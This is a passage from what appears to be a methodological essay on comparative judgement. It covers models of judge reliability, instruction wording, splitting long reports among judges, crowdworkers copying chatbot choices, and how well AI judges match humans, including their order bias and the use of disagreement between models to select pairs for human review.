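P(judge chooses A over B) = η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A)

If A beats B two times in three on the common scale, a judge with an η of 0.8 chooses A 60% of the time. A judge with an η of 0.5 is guessing. If η is below 0.5, the judge tends to choose the worse text, perhaps after misreading the instructions, and Crowd-BT counts the judge's votes as evidence for the opposite choice. It doesn't need several judges for each pair, because it compares every judge's choices with the common scale.

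Both methods need many choices from each judge. If a judge is right on eight out of ten pairs, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from roughly 50% to nearly 100%. The crowdworkers who compared TOEFL essays made only ten comparisons each, so weights estimated from their choices would have been mostly noise.

A more serious problem is that both methods estimate accuracy from agreement with other judges. Suppose seven judges always choose the longer text and three experts always choose the better one. The longer text is better in 60% of pairs. In the other 40%, the seven outvote the three, so the provisional answer is always the longer text. The seven match it every time, and the experts match it only 60% of the time. The model therefore gives nearly all the weight to the seven. Its answers are still right only 60% of the time, but the estimated accuracies make them look almost certain.

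Pairs with known answers can prevent this. If the better text is shorter in some of these pairs, the seven judges will get them wrong, and the model can lower those judges' weight. Lv and colleagues mixed pairs with predetermined answers into their judges' work for a similar purpose. The pairs have to contain the kinds of error that matter, since obvious ones would show only that the judges were paying attention. Known answers also impose the researchers' own view of quality, which is reasonable if one text contains a factual error, but less so if the texts differ only in style.

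### Clearer questions and shorter tasks

Researchers usually ask judges a very short question, though the wording varies. Sims and colleagues told judges to choose the better response, whereas Thwaites and colleagues asked which text a more advanced speaker had written. The question in *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* was about the text instead of the writer, and named second-language writing as the quality to judge. Naming the quality seems sensible, because "better" could mean more persuasive, more correct or more enjoyable. But these studies also used different essays and judges, so they can't show which wording works best.

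Advocates of short questions argue that detailed criteria stop judges from using their own knowledge. Thwaites and colleagues cite concerns in earlier research that marking rubrics can become "hyper-specific" and miss important aspects of quality. This reasoning is weaker for non-experts. A teacher asked only to "choose the better essay" already has ideas about argument and organisation, while a crowdworker may judge by spelling or length.

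Nakamura and colleagues provide some evidence that clearer instructions raise agreement. In one task, the three students decided whether passages were about an adversary's domestic politics, and their chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.27. When the same passages were classified again using rewritten instructions, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement rose to about 0.64.

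That is a large gain, but new judges would probably improve less, because the students had written the new rules and had already seen the passages. Several AI models also agreed more with the students under the new rules, which suggests the instructions did help. Two of the smaller models did worse, perhaps because the instructions had become too complicated for them. Long instructions might confuse some crowdworkers too.

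It is also easy to raise agreement in ways that make the comparisons less valid. Judges told to choose the essay with fewer spelling mistakes would agree very often. Nakamura and colleagues make the same point about keyword counts, which anyone can repeat exactly but which may not capture what a researcher wants to measure. Good instructions for comparing reports might instead specify whether a factual error outweighs poor organisation, which judges would otherwise decide for themselves.

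Another option is to ask about each quality separately. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they judged which answer was better overall. The researcher then has to decide how to combine the judgments. Bouwer and colleagues cite doubts about whether scores for separate aspects of writing add up to its overall quality, since a text can be grammatically perfect and still fail to make its point.

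Splitting long texts into sections and dividing them among judges can also make comparisons more reliable. In the earlier example of ten-section reports, a judge who reads only one section of each picks the better report 77% of the time (if the quality of the sections correlates at 0.5). If ten judges each read a different section, their majority picks the better report about 93% of the time (with a coin toss for ties). Together they read as much as one judge who reads both reports in full.

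The ten judges would not notice if page two contradicted page nine, or if the report left out the most important objection. They might also penalise a section for omitting something that another section explains. Splitting the report therefore works better for checking clarity and accuracy than for judging the overall argument. A sensible compromise would be for several people to judge sections and at least one person to read the whole of each report.

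### AI help and AI judges

Crowdworkers may ask a chatbot to choose for them, which makes their choices look more reliable than they are. Suppose every judge is right 84% of the time, but a third of them copy the same chatbot, which is also right 84% of the time. Agreement between two judges rises from 73% to 76%, because any two who copy the chatbot agree. But the accuracy of a three-judge majority falls from 93% to 91%, because some of the votes are copies. If the purpose is to learn what people prefer, copied choices are also unsuitable even when they are accurate, because they record the chatbot's choice instead of the judge's.

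Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and used several tests for bots. These measures make it less convenient to cheat with a chatbot, but a worker can still photograph the screen. Asking for written reasons doesn't solve the problem, since a chatbot can write those too. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded people for submitting reasons written by a chatbot.

AI help may be more useful when researchers control it. For instance, an AI model could list the factual claims in two reports so that judges know what to check. But judges may trust the model too much, as Hwang and colleagues' experts may have done on questions just outside their specialty. If researchers showed the list only after judges had made a first choice, they could at least measure how often judges changed their minds after seeing it.

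AI judges could replace crowdworkers entirely for some tasks. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 AI models, three PhD students and 165 crowdworkers the same instructions for classifying texts from 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.61. All the models except the oldest had between 0.47 and 0.64 agreement with the students on these tasks. On the other seven, the students' agreement with each other was only 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. The crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the models did on both sets of tasks.

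This is good evidence that current AI models can apply written rules to short texts better than crowdworkers, at least when PhD students set the standard. But the instructions may have suited the models. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, helped write them, and their format followed research on how to prompt AI models. The crowdworkers also judged only 20 texts per task, half of them chosen because the models disagreed about them.

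Most importantly, the task was to classify texts, which is very different from choosing the better one. A reader who ignores the instructions' definition of moral rhetoric is wrong, but a reader who prefers the plainer of two essays may just have different taste. An AI judge that agrees with PhD students can't replace that reader's opinion.

Comparing may help AI judges as well as people. Kim and Jo (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on American school essays averaging about 250 words in one set and 650 in the other. They measured the match with human marks by weighted kappa:

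| | Marking against a rubric | Comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.438 | 0.573 |
| GPT-4 | 0.567 | 0.674 |

Two human raters matched each other at 0.734. Part of the improvement probably came from the number of judgements, as in the GCSE study, since each essay's comparison score combined many choices. Kim and Jo also deliberately sampled essays from across the known range of marks, then stretched the comparison scores over that range to convert them to marks, which may have favoured comparison. A more detailed rubric made no significant difference when the models compared essays. Both models are now far out of date, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurately a current AI judge would mark.

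AI judges can favor the text they see first, just as a careless person can. Suppose an AI judge picks the better answer when the difference is clear, but picks the first answer in the 30% of pairs where it isn't. If an old chatbot's answers always come before those of an equally good new one, the old chatbot will win 65% of the time. Putting the answers in random order removes this advantage. Running every comparison in both orders also identifies the close pairs, because the judge's choice changes with the order. This takes little time with an AI judge, whereas a person would have to spend another half hour on two long reports and would probably remember their first choice.

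Asking the same model the same question repeatedly is much less informative. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven models ten times on every text. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, changed its answer at least once on only 2% of the texts that had divided the students, so its consistency did not show that those texts were easy. GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer on 41% of the texts that had divided the students and 11% of the others.

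Disagreement between models was a better guide to which texts divided the students. Two randomly chosen models disagreed on roughly 8% of the texts on which the students were unanimous and 25% of those on which the students were split. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review. A developer could do the same with pairs of long reports, having people spend most of their reading time on the pairs on which AI judges disagree. But if all the AI judges prefer confident answers, they will agree on the more confident report even when it is worse, and nobody will check it. People should therefore also judge a random sample of the pairs on which the AI judges agree.
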